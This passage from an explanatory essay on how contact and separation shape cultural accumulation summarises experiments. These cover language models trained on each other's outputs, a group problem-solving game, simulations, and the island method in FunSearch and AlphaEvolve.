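Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested the effect of contact by fine-tuning two copies of a small Llama model. One copy trained on science questions and the other on school maths problems, each with some shared text from books. Both models then wrote new text for a common pool and trained on a mixture of the pool and their original human data. They repeated this process for 15 generations.

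The table shows each model's average penalty per token (lower is better) at the start and the end, for a version with one billion weights.

| Data in later generations | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human data only | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 4.2 |
| Half human, half from the pool | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
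| From the pool only | 2.8 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

With the half-and-half mixture, each model got much better at the other's subject and hardly any worse at its own. Without the pool, each got worse at the other's subject. The pool alone also spread knowledge, but the maths model lost much of its skill at maths. Larger models and groups of three gave similar results.

Contact therefore worked as it does in Henrich's model, by giving each learner access to skills that its own group lacked. However, some of this knowledge may have come directly from human writing, because the models wrote the pooled text by completing prompts from the private datasets.

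The models' outputs also became more alike. With the half-and-half mixture, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science and from 0.88 to 0.93 on maths. Vu and colleagues regard this as a risk of homogenization, but two models that have both learned some science should give similar answers to science questions. On the shared book text, which is a better test, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.64. It rose to 0.59 when the models trained only on human data, so exchanging text accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.14 increase.

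The gain from contact is also likely to run out. Once two models have acquired each other's knowledge, further contact adds nothing unless at least one of them keeps learning from another source.

### Why less contact can produce more discoveries

Contact spreads good ideas, but it can make a group abandon other ideas too early. Derex and Boyd (2016) demonstrated this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* with 144 students who played a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 attempts to mix a remedy for a virus, using three ingredients at a time. Some mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, which players could use to make better mixtures and potentially unlock more ingredients. Players could progress along two paths, A and B. To get past the third ingredient on either path, they had to combine it with the third ingredient from the other.

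After every attempt, players in half of the groups saw what everyone else in their group had made. Each of the other groups began as three isolated pairs. After 36 attempts, players started making short visits to other pairs, one at a time.

| Third ingredient discovered | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| On path A | 50% | 92% |
| On path B | 33% | 67% |
| On both paths | 0% | 58% |

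The fully connected groups did better at first. When one member found a useful ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two attempts, and the whole group followed the same path. Starting over on the other path would have lowered their scores for a while. On average, these groups stopped improving after 35 attempts. All seven partly connected groups that discovered both ingredients later combined them.

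Separation doesn't guarantee variety. In three of the twelve partly connected groups, all three pairs took the same path and had nothing new to show one another. We would expect the same proportion, a quarter, if each pair chose its path at random. With six isolated players instead of three pairs, the figure would fall to about 3 per cent, but each player would have to make every discovery alone.

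Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress required both paths, and players could copy a recipe perfectly. They acknowledge that small, isolated groups would lose more skills outside the laboratory. They also discuss an experiment by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups did better. In that task, players could move directly from any solution to any other, so a group that had settled on a mediocre solution could still switch to a better one.

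*Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) added copying errors to the problem. In its simulation, each discovery opens two further possibilities, and more complex discoveries are harder to copy. A single large group could preserve complex discoveries but explored too few paths, while many tiny groups explored more but kept losing what they found. Culture accumulated fastest at an intermediate level of separation.

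In another simulation, from *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, more connections always led to more highly developed skills but reduced the number of different skills. The average payoff was highest with a moderate number of connections. In terms of Henrich's equation, contact raises *N* but can reduce the useful part of β by making learners' attempts more alike. In Fay and colleagues' paper-plane study, people who saw more planes copied each one less closely, which suggests another drawback of contact.

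### Separate groups of AI agents and programs

Nisioti and colleagues tested similar arrangements with AI in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022). Their agents learned by reinforcement to combine simple elements into new ones. They shared their experiences with some or all of their group, and these shared experiences changed the agents' weights. Groups whose connections changed over time did best when there were many possible combinations and early successes could mislead. Sharing helped less when there was one clear path to follow.

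*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) tested groups of language models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones. Groups with changing connections again beat fully connected groups. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the result concerns what a group can find by exchanging messages, not what its members permanently learn.

FunSearch, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 to search for new mathematical constructions, keeps the programs it generates in separate groups called *islands*. It prompts a language model with a few successful programs from a single island, and the model writes a new one, which an automatic evaluator runs and scores. At intervals, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a top program from one of the surviving islands. Good ideas can therefore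 spread, but an early success doesn't immediately take over every island.

AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system that can edit much longer programs, also draws on the island method. It combines this method with keeping the best programs of several different kinds, even if some score lower than others.

Both systems change programs but leave the weights of the models that write them unchanged. Islands preserve different approaches, but the same models write the programs on every island. If those models never produce a certain kind of solution, adding islands won't help much.

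### Conversations between fixed models

Text can lose variety as models pass it to one another, even without retraining. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues (2024) had each model in a chain write its own version of a text and pass it to the next. They tracked the texts' positivity, toxicity, difficulty and length. Small biases that were hard to notice in one version built up along the chain, and texts that started out different could become more alike on these measures. The effect was stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom, such as when they had to write something new instead of rephrasing the text.

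As in the image-and-caption loops, the output narrows but the models lose no knowledge.

The same distinction applies to agent-only social networks such as Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. An agent that reads a post there may repeat its ideas or save some of them in notes, but reading does not change the weights of the underlying model. The posts would become part of a lineage only if a developer trained a later model on them. That model would learn whatever habits the agents had picked up from one another, and every copy of it would share them.
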